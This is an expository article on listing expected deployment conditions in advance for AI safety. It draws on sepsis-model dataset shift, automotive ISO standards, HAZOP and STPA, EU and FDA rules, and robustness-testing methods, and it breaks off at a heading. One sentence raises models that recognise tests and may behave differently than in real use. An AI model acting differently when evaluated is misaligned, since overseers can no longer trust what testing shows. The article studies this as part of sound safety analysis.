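# Listing Expected Deployment Conditions in Advance and the Limits of Such Lists for AI Safety

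## What listing deployment conditions in advance means

Machine-learning systems, which learn their behavior from example data, often operate under conditions that differ from those in which they were trained and tested. Developers can prepare by listing, before release, which features of the setting may change and by how much, and then testing the system under each change. Engineers of automated vehicles have built international standards around such descriptions, and medical researchers have tried something similar with diagnostic models. How much safety such lists can provide is disputed, since developers can list only the conditions they think of.

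Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, studied a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model uses 17 facts about a patient, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. Their data came from 278,947 emergency visits at Hospital A, where clinicians ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients. The model was less accurate at Hospital B, which was in the same network and had a similar mix of patients, but where clinicians ordered the test for 23% of them.

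The loss was small, and the three researchers judged the model safe under a wide range of ordering habits, but they expected it to perform worse at hospitals that test nearly everyone. When clinicians order a test selectively, the order suggests that someone suspects illness, and a model can learn to rely on that signal. The signal is much weaker when most patients get the test.

A reviewer could have listed this difference before the model reached Hospital B. Subbaswamy and colleagues in effect did this. They named test ordering as what could vary, held the patient population fixed, and searched Hospital A's records for the ordering patterns under which the model did worst. They could not have used the same records to learn how the model would perform in an intensive care unit, because some events there never happen in an emergency department. This method can examine a difference only if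 someone has named it and the data contain some trace of it.

### The basic terms

A *deployment shift* is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and the conditions in which people use it. Researchers also call this dataset shift or distribution shift. The sepsis case is unusually simple because one condition changed and most others stayed the same. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compares patient data from three intensive-care databases, two at a time, and in each pair between 18 and 29 of 48 measured characteristics differed strongly. Some differences have little to do with patients. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, researchers applied models for childhood appendicitis at a second hospital, and performance dropped. Their possible explanations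 included referral habits and the way each hospital's staff wrote their notes.

An *attribute* is a nameable feature of a situation that can take different values. The test-ordering rate is an attribute of a hospital, and 11% and 23% are two values that rate can take. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, list race, gender, type of clothing and color of clothing as attributes of a pedestrian. For an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, the length of the run is an attribute.

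An *attribute-level description* is a written statement of which attributes may change in deployment, and to what values. For the sepsis model, it might read: "The ordering rate may be from 5% to 40%; patients' ages and the share with sepsis stay the same as at Hospital A." Conditions in the developer's description are *listed*, and all others are *unlisted*. Listing a condition does not mean approving it, since a developer may list heavy snow to rule it out.

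The *operating domain* is the set of conditions for which a developer declares a system fit. In driving it is called the operational design domain, and *Road Vehicles* (2023), standard 34503 of the International Organization for Standardization, specifies how to write one. A manufacturer that lists a general attribute, such as rainfall, declares the car fit for every kind of rainfall. If the car can handle only light rain, the manufacturer must state a limit, such as less than 2.5 millimeters an hour. Attributes may also depend on one another. For example, a car might have a top speed of 70 km/h in dry conditions and 40 km/h in rain.

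ISO distinguishes the operating domain, which describes a car, from two concepts that are easily confused with it. The "target operational domain" is the set of real conditions in the place where the car will drive, and the "current operational domain" is the set of conditions around the car at a given moment. ISO acknowledges that in practice no operating domain will cover every attribute or occurrence in the target domain.

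A *stress test* is a test of a system under a deliberately changed or difficult condition. An example would be running the sepsis model on records selected so that test orders are twice as common. Stress tests can also go outside the operating domain. ISO calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and beyond it. The tests beyond it are partly to check that a car does not switch on its automation where the automation should not run.

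### Conditions, failures and harms

Some safety lists contain conditions of use, such as glare or a crosswind. Others contain ways the system may fail, such as a camera no longer detecting the lane markings, and still others contain harms, such as a collision with a pedestrian. A thorough list of one kind may not be enough to produce thorough lists of the others.

In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, written for the US road-safety agency, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) analyzed a generic "highway chauffeur", a system that drives on highways while a human stays ready to take over. They listed 210 variables describing roads, weather and other road users. Another list has 81 triggering events (circumstances that can set off dangerous behavior). Of these, 59 stem from the limits of sensors, algorithms and other parts of the system, and 22 from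 foreseeable misuse by the driver. Separate lists cover four hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, such as leaving the lane, and the types of crash that could follow.

Their glare example shows why one list would not have been enough. The condition of use is glare, which the car meets on a highway in good weather, well inside its operating domain. If the glare is too much for the forward camera, the system may fail by losing the lane markings, and the car may drift out of its lane. The harm depends on the road. Becker and colleagues expect a sideswipe on a multi-lane highway, a head-on crash in a reversible lane, and a collision with a pedestrian on a single-lane road with people at its edge.

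An analyst who has written down only "glare" does not know from this that the camera is the weak point or who is likely to get hurt. Nor can the analyst work back from "the car leaves its lane" to glare, because a car can leave its lane for many other reasons, such as an outdated map. Even a developer with a good list of harms still needs a list of conditions to test under.

Lists of failures also miss hazards when they cover only things that break. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), standard 21448, deals with hazards that arise even when no electronic part is faulty. For example, a camera can be working as designed but not be good enough to handle glare. A driver can also trigger a hazard, even in perfect weather with perfect equipment, by believing the automation is on when it is off. The standard therefore has separate terms for the triggering condition, the insufficiency in the system and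 the resulting hazard.

### Known and unknown hazardous conditions

The same standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the designers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) uses the usual numbering for the four resulting areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
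| **Known to the designers** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown to the designers** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Engineers do not search for Area 4 scenarios, which nobody has thought of but the car would handle anyway.

Suppose test drivers first encounter the glare problem on a particular curve. Their report moves the problem from Area 3 to Area 2, but the car is still as dangerous as it was the day before. The engineers then modify the system or restrict where it may operate, and once they have shown that the remedy works, the scenario moves to Area 1. Moving a condition from unknown to known therefore allows engineers to address the danger but does not itself reduce it.

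Becker and colleagues asked industry experts how such discoveries are made. The experts named structured analysis and guided brainstorming, driving on roads and test tracks, and simulation. They said they combine these methods, so that once a road test has turned up a new kind of scenario, engineers can run many variations of it in simulation. Listing conditions in advance is an attempt to discover them at a desk, before anyone meets them on the road. The experts agreed that Area 3 is unlikely ever to be empty. According to Madala and Do, the standards therefore concentrate on showing that unknown conditions are rare and on collecting them as they turn up.

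In the four-way division, "unknown" means unknown to the engineers, which is separate from whether the model handles a condition correctly. A model may correctly detect a pedestrian in an outfit that no engineer considered, since models generalize to some extent beyond their training examples. It may also miss people whom every engineer knows to exist. Madala and Do imagine a team that knows about human racial diversity but assumes that its pedestrian detector works equally well for everyone, and never checks. They contrast this with a pedestrian in a reflective costume, which the team has never come across. Both conditions belong in Area 3 until something exposes them, but in the first case the team overlooked something it already knew, and a well-placed question might have been enough to bring it up.

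### Four ways a list can fall short

An unknown hazardous condition slips past a written list in one of several ways, and it helps to have names for them.

The simplest gap is a *missing attribute*, where the feature that changed appears nowhere in the description. A reviewer of the sepsis model who listed only age, sex and the share of patients with the disease would have had no entry for how clinicians order tests. No amount of testing across ages would have made up for that omission.

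A *missing value* occurs when the list includes an attribute but not the value that turned up. If the reviewer had listed ordering rates from 5% to 15%, Hospital B's 23% would have fallen outside that range. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), a draft of standard 21448, gives the example of a driving system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. Its developers had surely thought of road signs, but not of these uncommon ones.

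An *untested combination* consists of listed values that nobody tried together. Becker and colleagues describe a triggering event of this kind. When lane markings disappear, a lane-centering system commonly follows the vehicle in front, which works well enough if that vehicle is driven steadily. A swerving vehicle ahead does little harm while the markings are clear. But if the markings are missing and the vehicle ahead swerves, the car may copy the swerve. Such combinations are hard to cover because there are so many. Even if each of the 210 variables in that study were a yes or no, there would be 21,945 pairs of variables and more than 1.5 million triples, though many of these could not occur on a real road.

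A list with no gaps can still fail because of a *wrong belief about the actual conditions*. The list has the right attribute and values, and the tests went well, but a person or system is mistaken about which condition holds now. For example, a highway chauffeur may use a map to decide whether it is on a road inside its operating domain. If the map is out of date, the software can treat the car as inside the domain when it is outside. The driver who wrongly thinks the automation is on makes the same sort of mistake, as would a hospital whose managers sincerely report selective testing while the night shift tests everybody. Checking the actual conditions against the list during use helps with this problem, but adding entries to the list does not. For that reason, ISO treats it as essential that a car compare its surroundings with its declared domain as it drives.

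Whether a condition counts as a missing value or a missing attribute depends on how the list is worded. The reflective costume is a missing value if the list includes "type of clothing" with a dozen other values, but a missing attribute if the list leaves out clothing altogether. A fair comparison uses the list as it stood before the failure, because afterward it is tempting to mentally reword the list until the condition seems to have been nearly included.

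### Three positions

The first position is that developers should list the attributes and values that may change, test the system's safety under each, and restrict its use wherever it fails. The second is that they should instead sample real use, because actual cases include conditions that nobody would have thought to list. The third is that lists and samples will both miss something that matters, so developers should design and release systems in ways that limit the damage from an unlisted condition.

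Few people need to choose only one of these views. ISO asks for a written operating domain and, because the domain will be incomplete, for fallback maneuvers when a car is outside it. People disagree about where to put the effort and how much confidence each kind of work earns, and those disagreements depend on a few factual questions.

One question is how many hazardous conditions competent experts leave off their lists, and whether people notice the omissions when shown a list. If there are few omissions, or if a technique such as scenario planning (preparing for several contrasting written futures instead of one forecast) reliably exposes them, then sampling has less to add. A second question is whether good behavior in listed conditions carries over to unlisted ones. If it does, a list with many omissions can still serve its purpose, but otherwise each omission is a separate danger. A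 third is whether a model behaves in a test as it would in the real condition. This matters to anyone who relies on testing before release, especially when a model can recognize that it is being tested. A fourth is whether anyone could have listed in advance the conditions in which deployed systems have failed, and which of the four gaps let those conditions through.

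## The case for listing conditions and testing within them

Safety engineers who favor written lists argue that a safety claim should be specific enough to test. Suppose a company builds an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. If the company claims only that the agent is safe, a tester doesn't know what to try. A testable claim would be that the agent pays each approved invoice exactly once, even if the bank takes ten minutes to confirm a payment. The tester could then delay some confirmations, and a single double payment would refute the claim. For a similar reason, *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) tells analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when they describe hazards. The analyst should name the condition to prevent, turn it into a requirement, and note which loss the requirement guards against, so that a reviewer can trace the requirement to the loss.

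A developer with a list can also rule out some uses. If tests show that the agent mishandles foreign currencies, the company can block those invoices until engineers fix the problem. Some of the 126 safety measures that Becker and colleagues proposed for their highway chauffeur restrict use in this way. The system should not switch on if it detects that a trailer has changed the vehicle's dimensions, and it should drop to a lower level of automation if it has not verified its map for a number of days, which they left unspecified. Someone or something must still enforce such rules. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that designers have often left this to a human operator, such as a pilot who is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. An agent working overnight may have no operator to enforce its limits.

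A written limit also helps settle who should have prevented a failure. If the agent pays twice after an eight-minute delay, its developer's claim was false, but if the delay was an hour, the company that connected the agent to a slow bank exceeded the stated limit. A developer could abuse this by declaring a very narrow domain and blaming users for everything outside it. The driving standard, ISO (2022), partly guards against this. It counts activating a highway driving system in a city as misuse, but still requires manufacturers to analyze such foreseeable misuse as a possible trigger of hazardous behavior.

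When the agent fails under a condition that nobody listed, engineers can add the condition and test every later version against it. A team without a list could do much of this by saving the failed run and replaying it, but a list also helps testers find neighboring cases. Once "confirmation delay" is an attribute on the list, they can try a minute, an hour, and a delay during a restart, as well as the delay that caused the failure.

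Listing conditions and testing within them depends on people thinking of the conditions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) argues that developers give up on this too easily. It points out that when a company calls a harm an "unintended consequence", this means only that nobody anticipated it. A structured search might have found the harm, but few developers outside traditional safety-critical fields such as aviation carry one out.

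### How engineers search for conditions

In *failure mode and effects analysis*, an analyst starts by listing a system's parts, then lists the ways each could fail and how each failure would affect the whole system. For example, the part of the invoice agent that reads scanned documents could misplace a decimal point, and the agent would then pay ten times too much. From that entry, the analyst can identify a safeguard, such as human approval for unusually large sums, and a condition to test, such as faint or creased scans.

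A *fault tree* starts from the harm. The analyst writes "the agent pays a fraudster" at the top and works down through the events that could produce it, marking where any one event is enough and where several must happen together. Suppose a forged invoice gets paid only if both the agent and a human approver miss the forgery. If each misses one forgery in 20 and their mistakes are independent, one in 400 will get past both. But if the approver usually trusts the agent's verdict, the true figure could be close to one in 20. Leveson and Thomas object more generally that such calculations treat failures as random events with stable probabilities, when software and people do not behave that way.

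A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) is a team exercise from the chemical industry. The team combines each location or action in the design with guide words, typically "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Each combination describes a deviation from what the designers intended. The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and what already protects against it.

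When the team applies the guide word "more" to the action "pay an approved invoice", the deviation is that the agent pays too much, for example by paying twice. The team finds that the bank might accept a payment but confirm it late, so the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again. The supplier would then hold double the sum, and the company may not notice until the end of the month. The bank already rejects duplicate reference numbers, but someone on the team points out that the agent creates a new reference for each attempt. The team adds "confirmation delay" to the list of attributes, with values up to ten minutes, and asks the engineers to keep the same reference when the agent retries.

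Nobody on that team needed to have seen a double payment before. But "more" could also have meant paying more suppliers than the manager approved, and the team might have missed that. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, write that guide words can produce a very complete set of deviations, but the result depends heavily on the skill of the leader and the team, who may consider the right deviation and still fail to see a cause. In their survey of ten offshore operating companies, a large majority had modified the industry's guidelines for the method, and a few recorded only the items that called for action. A later reviewer cannot tell from such records whether the team considered a guide word and found nothing, or skipped it.

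*Systems-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, is meant to catch accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of rental cars that halted a ferry service in Washington State. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferry's movement triggered the device in the parked cars, and they could not be unloaded until tow trucks arrived.

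STPA has four steps. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, each of which gives commands and receives feedback. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and the table applies them to the invoice agent's command to pay.

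| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A clinic's oxygen supplier goes unpaid and stops deliveries |
| The controller gives it when it should not | The agent pays a forged invoice |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays after a manager has withdrawn approval |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The agent keeps paying a subscription after the contract has ended |

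In the last step, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. Perhaps the agent pays an invoice after its approval has been withdrawn because it reads the approvals only once, at the start of a run, and then works through the invoices for six hours. Nothing has broken, and short test runs would rarely expose the problem. The analysts now have a reason to list run length as an attribute and to test what happens when approvals change during a run.

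Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison made, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more. However, Leveson created the method, and the handbook cites only workshop presentations for these results.

Critics usually complain that STPA takes experts a long time. Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the work by having GPT-4o draft much of an analysis for a simple product, a ChatGPT assistant that recommends hiking trails. With its help they identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the product, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard they would not have anticipated was that the assistant might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions.

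These numbers show that drafting a list now takes little effort, but they do not measure how much of the real danger the list covers, since the example did not test it against failures that hikers had met. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards, because reviewers find it harder to see what is missing from a long list. Some of the 50 items also describe a missing remedy rather than a hazard, such as the lack of a dashboard for monitoring performance.

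### The procedure for driving functions

The ISO 21448 standard combines this kind of search with testing and monitoring. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the standard clause by clause and uses an automatic emergency brake as a worked example.

The engineers begin by specifying what the function does and where it should operate. They then identify hazardous vehicle behavior, and under the standard this search should extend beyond the operating domain. One hazard is that the emergency brake could activate for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The engineers also decide how much risk is acceptable. In the standard's example, unintended braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers.

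Engineers next look for weaknesses in the system and the triggering conditions that expose them. ISO gives the example of an automatic braking system that misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. If the risk is too high, the engineers improve the system or restrict its use, then repeat the analysis.

They then test the known hazardous scenarios. The standard requires enough tests to cover the relevant scenarios, but Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, complain that it does not explain how to choose them. Their description of highway driving, written to test one cruise-control function, has 197 features that combine into about 152 trillion scenarios. They chose 80 scenarios designed to cover the features in pairs and measured how many of 62 planted faults these exposed. Random sets of 80 scenarios exposed about as many faults at the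 median, but their results varied more, so at least in this experiment, choosing scenarios systematically made testing more dependable.

Even perfect coverage of the list would leave the unknown hazardous scenarios, and the standard has a separate clause for them. Engineers must show with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk from these scenarios is acceptable. One method is to drive a long way on real roads and count hazardous events. Let *A* be the highest acceptable number of events per kilometer. If events occur independently and at a constant average rate, a car that is only just acceptable has a probability of e^(−*A*τ) of driving τ kilometers without one. The engineers choose a small probability α that they are willing to accept of passing a car that is too dangerous, and solve for the distance:

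τ = −ln(α) / *A*

With α at 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so if the acceptable rate is one event per million kilometers, the car must drive about three million kilometers without an event. If one occurs, the car fails the test, and the engineers cannot change the result by driving further. They have to start a new test, after modifying the car if the event was serious enough.

This calculation does not require anyone to know what the unknown scenarios are, but Betschinske and colleagues stress that it is valid only if the test routes sufficiently cover the conditions the car will meet. Driving three million kilometers in a dry climate provides little evidence about how the car handles snow. A list of conditions is still useful because someone has to decide which roads, seasons and traffic to include in the sample, and the description of the operating domain is the obvious place to start. The distances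 required also become impractical for highly automated cars. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce them and found that all had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing.

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that manufacturers must set up field monitoring before they release a function. After release, manufacturers may have to reassess its risk if a new hazard comes to light or an assumption changes, for example about traffic rules. Useful warning signs include emergency reactions by the system and unexpected takeovers by the driver, and only customers' cars can supply that information.

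Under the standard, a manufacturer may release a car while unknown hazardous scenarios remain, provided it can argue that their risk is low enough. As Reichenbächer and colleagues note, that risk depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm would be, as well as on how many there are, so missing one common scenario may matter more than missing many rare ones.

### What the law asks developers to foresee

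The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this work a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using it as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks that may emerge under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Unlike ISO's definition of misuse, the Act's wording does not exclude people who intend to cause harm.

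Article 9 also requires providers to evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring after release, so the law, like the driving standard, provides for risks that the first analysis missed. The Act as adopted applies these duties to hiring software and similar systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 9 binds a particular provider in late 2026 therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal.

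The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses lists to regulate changes to medical AI. Congress authorized "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI software two years later. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the modifications it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

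The maker of a sepsis model could, for example, plan to retrain it on records from hospitals that test nearly every patient. But the plan covers changes to the device, and deployment conditions can shift while the device stays the same. If clinicians at a hospital begin ordering many more tests, the plan by itself may not prompt anyone to check the model.

### Models without a fixed operating domain

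The main objection to applying this approach to modern AI is that a general-purpose model has no fixed operating domain. An emergency brake has one function, but people use the same language model to write software, ask about symptoms and plan holidays. Its developer cannot exclude most of the world's activities or list the conditions of each. The ISO driving standard formally covers a similar case, because it includes fully automated cars, whose operating domain is unlimited by definition. But those cars only drive, and their engineers know roughly what kind of harm to expect, whereas the possible harms from a general-purpose model are as open-ended as the conditions it operates in.

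Defenders of listing can reply that people use a model through products, and that each product can have its own domain. The trail assistant runs on a general-purpose model, yet Hong and colleagues could say who would use it, where its trail information came from and who could change it. They also identified an unsafe action in which data scientists upgrade the underlying model without checking how the new version works with the trail database. The company behind such a product can list "new model version" as a condition and repeat its tests whenever the version changes.

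The AI Act divides responsibility in much the same way. Since August 2, 2025, developers of newly released general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them, though some open-source models are exempt. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, takes on a provider's duties for that use.

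But people may still use a product outside its intended domain. A hiker can ask the trail assistant about chest pain, and as far as Hong and colleagues could tell, the only limits on its answers were the developers' written instructions to the model and ChatGPT's built-in safeguards. The reply works best for products like the invoice agent, where the company controls which documents come in and which payments can go out. It works least well for a general assistant offered to the public, because the developer can list languages, conversation lengths and available tools, and test under each, but cannot list what people will ask it to do.

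## How a written condition becomes a test

To turn a list entry such as "patients may be older" or "the bank may confirm late" into a test, an engineer has to decide how large the change will be and what stays the same, and then find or make examples. Late confirmations are easy to produce because an engineer can program a simulated bank to wait, but examples of older patients are harder to find. Researchers have developed ways to test such changes with existing data, but these work only if certain things stay fixed.

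### The attribute model

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe every input to a model by its attributes. The input *x* might be a mammogram. One attribute is the label, which the model has to predict, such as whether the image shows cancer. Another might be the hospital that took the image. The probability of meeting a certain input with certain attributes is

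p(attributes, *x*) = p(attributes) × p(*x* | attributes)

The first factor on the right is how common each combination of attributes is, and the second is how likely each input is, given its attributes. This split is always valid, but Wiles and colleagues also assume that only the first factor changes between training and use. Under this assumption, a larger share of patients may come from Hospital B than in training, but a mammogram of a given cancer at Hospital B still looks the same.

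They illustrate the possible changes with simple colored shapes. Suppose a model must name the shape (ellipse, heart or square), each shape can be red, green or blue, and all nine combinations are equally common in the test data. The training data can differ from the test data in three ways.

- In a *spurious correlation*, attributes go together in training but not in the test. If most ellipses in training are blue and most hearts are red, the model can learn to call blue things ellipses, and it will then get blue hearts wrong. The same data would do no harm if the task were to name the color.
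- In *low-data drift*, some values are rare in training. The model may see only a handful of red shapes in training, though a third of the test shapes are red.
- In an *unseen data shift*, a value is missing from training altogether, so the model meets its first red shape in the test. Wiles and colleagues require at least two other colors in training, since a model that has seen only one color has had no chance to learn that color is irrelevant.

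The link between test orders and illness at Hospital A, which the sepsis model relies on, is close to a spurious correlation.

For a label and one other attribute, combinations of these three shifts can produce any change the model allows. For example, the probability of a red heart is p(heart | red) × p(red). A spurious correlation changes p(heart | red), and the other two shifts change p(red). Wiles and colleagues used these definitions to compare 19 training methods and found that none was best across all datasets and shifts.

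### What the attribute model rules out

If Hospital A replaces its scanner, the mix of hospitals and diagnoses stays the same, but the images look different. The second factor, p(*x* | attributes), has changed, so rearranging the old images will not show how the model handles the new ones.

If the developer had listed "scanner" as an attribute, the same event would have been a change in the first factor, which the attribute model allows. Write *u* for an attribute that nobody named. Then

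p(*x* | named attributes) = Σ p(*x* | named attributes, *u*) × p(*u* | named attributes)

where the sum runs over all values of *u*. When the new scanner becomes more common, the last term changes, and so the left-hand side usually changes too. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how complete the list is. Wiles and colleagues allow for a "possibly extremely large" set of attributes, which makes the assumption more believable, but nobody could write such a list down.

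Even a named attribute can mislead if the list does not include the reason it changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service, partly from how much they listen. Recorded listening may fall because people are losing interest, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because a fault in the company's data system has replaced some people's figures with zeros, even though they listen as much as ever.

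Leest and colleagues simulated both the change in people's behavior and the fault. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by giving more weight to old records that resembled the new ones. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when behavior had changed, but by 0.16 when the fault was to blame. In the case of the fault, assuming that nothing had happened gave a smaller error, 0.09. The condition "recorded listening may fall" is therefore too vague to test, and a developer should list the two causes separately.

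### Searching old data for the worst case

When the assumption does hold, an engineer can test a shift without collecting anything new, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did with the sepsis model. Changing test ordering while the patients stay the same amounts to splitting the data into three factors and replacing only the middle one:

P(demographics, disease) × P(test order | demographics, disease) × P(everything else | test order, demographics, disease)

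The user chooses a fraction, say 40%. The method then looks for the 40% of patients on whom the model does worst, taking 40% of every kind of patient so that the mix of ages and illness stays the same. For example, the records might include 100 healthy women of 60, with the test ordered for ten of them. If the model makes more mistakes on healthy patients who had the test, the method keeps all ten and fills the remaining 30 places from the other 90. The ordering rate among these women rises from 10% to 25%, as if they had visited a hospital where clinicians order the test more often.

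Without the restriction, the search can end up testing something other than the written condition. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let patients' features vary freely, the worst-case group had a very different age distribution from the real patients. A poor result in that group might have had more to do with age than with how clinicians order tests.

They checked the method against Hospital B. When they kept 39% of Hospital A's patients, the ordering rate in the worst-case group was 23%, the same as at Hospital B. The model's estimated accuracy in that group was close to its actual accuracy at Hospital B. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single check at a similar hospital.

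The worst-case groups also let a reviewer compare the model with whatever the hospital would use instead. The sepsis model was more accurate than qSOFA, a simple warning score, in worst-case groups of every size. A reviewer who knew only that the model gets worse when clinicians order more tests might have rejected it in favor of something less accurate.

The fraction is hard to choose. Small groups give noisy estimates and can also be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag) simulates a hospital that tests 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. If the user asks for the worst 20%, the method can fill the group entirely with healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. The model does worst on this group, but no real hospital tests only healthy patients.

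### Stating how far a condition may move

Thams and colleagues have the user describe the shift directly, with a number δ for how far each probability may move. They work in log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 50% and adding a constant cannot push a probability above 100%. In their simulated hospital, the log-odds of a test are −1 for a healthy patient and +1 for a sick one. With δ = 1 for everyone, these become 0 and 2, so clinicians test 50% of healthy patients and 88% of sick ones. The user can also set separate limits for the two groups to exclude the hospital that tests only the healthy. The set of all shifts within the limits is a *robustness set*.

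One way to estimate performance under a shift is to reweight the existing records. In this example, the share of healthy patients with a test rises from 27% to 50%, so each of their records counts 1.86 times. The share without a test falls from 73% to 50%, so each of those counts 0.68 times. The weighted average of the model's errors then estimates its error rate at the imagined hospital.

Reweighting works badly when the shift is large, because a few records with enormous weights can determine the whole result. It is also hard to search through many possible shifts for the worst one. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the model's average error, or loss, with a curve:

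loss after shift ≈ current loss + δᵀ*g* + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

Here δ can be a list of numbers, one for each probability that may move. The vector *g* contains the slopes, or how quickly the loss begins to rise as each probability moves, and the matrix *H* contains the curvature. Both can come from the existing data. For example, if errors are larger for tested patients than for similar untested patients, the slope for test ordering is positive. Fast algorithms can find the highest point of such a curve within the user's limits. The approximation gets less reliable as the shift grows.

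They tried this on a model that classifies faces as male or female. They used computer-generated faces so they could produce new images for any shift and check their estimates. The list of attributes included age, baldness, lipstick and glasses, and 31 numbers described how their probabilities could change. The model was 91.2% accurate on the original mix of faces. Under the worst shift the method found, accuracy fell to 87.4% on average.

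The shifts that caused this drop in accuracy were also small. In a typical case, the share of older women who were bald rose from 5% to 11%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92% to 87%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. When Thams and colleagues allowed shifts four times as large, accuracy fell by an average of 23 points. Their method also found a more damaging shift than a search by reweighting did in 96% of trials, and it took a hundredth of a second instead of two seconds.

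A developer could learn from this that the classifier relies on hair and lipstick without having guessed it, but someone still had to put baldness and lipstick on the list. Thams and colleagues warn that if the specified shifts leave out important changes, the worst-case result may be too optimistic and give false confidence. The method also shares the attribute model's main assumption, since it can change how many faces have glasses but not how the glasses look.

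When the old data contain very few examples of a condition, an engineer may have to make some. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes training a second model to imitate the available records and then using it to generate as many more as needed, for instance of older patients. This gave better estimates of performance under shifts than the real records alone. However, the generated records are only as good as the imitation, and van Breugel and colleagues assume, as the others do, that everything else keeps its old relationship to the named variables.

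### A list for robots

Engineers who can simulate a system's surroundings can create a condition instead of looking for traces of it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a recent example, extends LIBERO, a popular set of tabletop tasks for robot arms, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many control programs, or *policies*, now succeed at nearly all of the original tasks. Yet some still reach for the soup after someone has removed it, or make almost the same movements when the instruction is gibberish.

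The benchmark has 22 *static* shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, and 20 *runtime* shifts, which happen while it is working. Static shifts include a moved target, a higher shelf, a similar-looking object nearby, a tilted camera and a reworded instruction. During a runtime shift, the basket may move after the robot has picked up the soup, a camera may cut out, or the gripper may fail to close on the first attempt. The researchers applied these shifts to LIBERO's tasks and reviewed all 1,648 resulting variants six times to make sure each could still be completed. For example, an obstacle in the robot's path must leave the robot another way around.

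The 17 policies tested on eight tasks succeeded between 64% and 98.5% of the time under normal conditions. Success fell by an average of about 32 percentage points under the static shifts and 26.5 under the runtime shifts. A good score under normal conditions did not reliably predict a good score under the shifts. FastWAM, for example, scored higher than π0.5 under normal conditions (97.8% against 93.3%) but lower under runtime shifts (70.1% against 73.8%).

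The averages don't show how much results differed between conditions. Rewording the instruction did little harm. But when the researchers changed the timing of the robot's control, for instance by adding a fixed delay, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded 5% of the time or less. Someone listing conditions by intuition might well have ranked new wording above a slight delay.

The results also show why a condition needs to include when a change happens as well as what changes. LingBot-VA, the best policy under normal conditions, succeeded 57% of the time when the basket or other destination was in an unusual place from the start, but only 29% when it moved partway through. The pattern reversed for the camera, with 6% success when it was out of position from the start and 61% when it moved during the task, perhaps because some of those movements were brief. The condition "the camera may move" could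 therefore lead to a reassuring test result or an alarming one, depending on how an engineer reads it.

Even this long list has gaps, some of them deliberate. The researchers did not vary weight, friction or stiffness, so a developer worried about slippery packaging would not find it on the list. When the robot "drops" an object, the simulator places it somewhere within reach. The benchmark also measures task success, not safety. A robot that stops when it can no longer see the basket gets the same score as one that throws the soup on the floor. To turn these conditions into safety tests, a developer would also need a list of things the robot must never do.

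### Testing combinations
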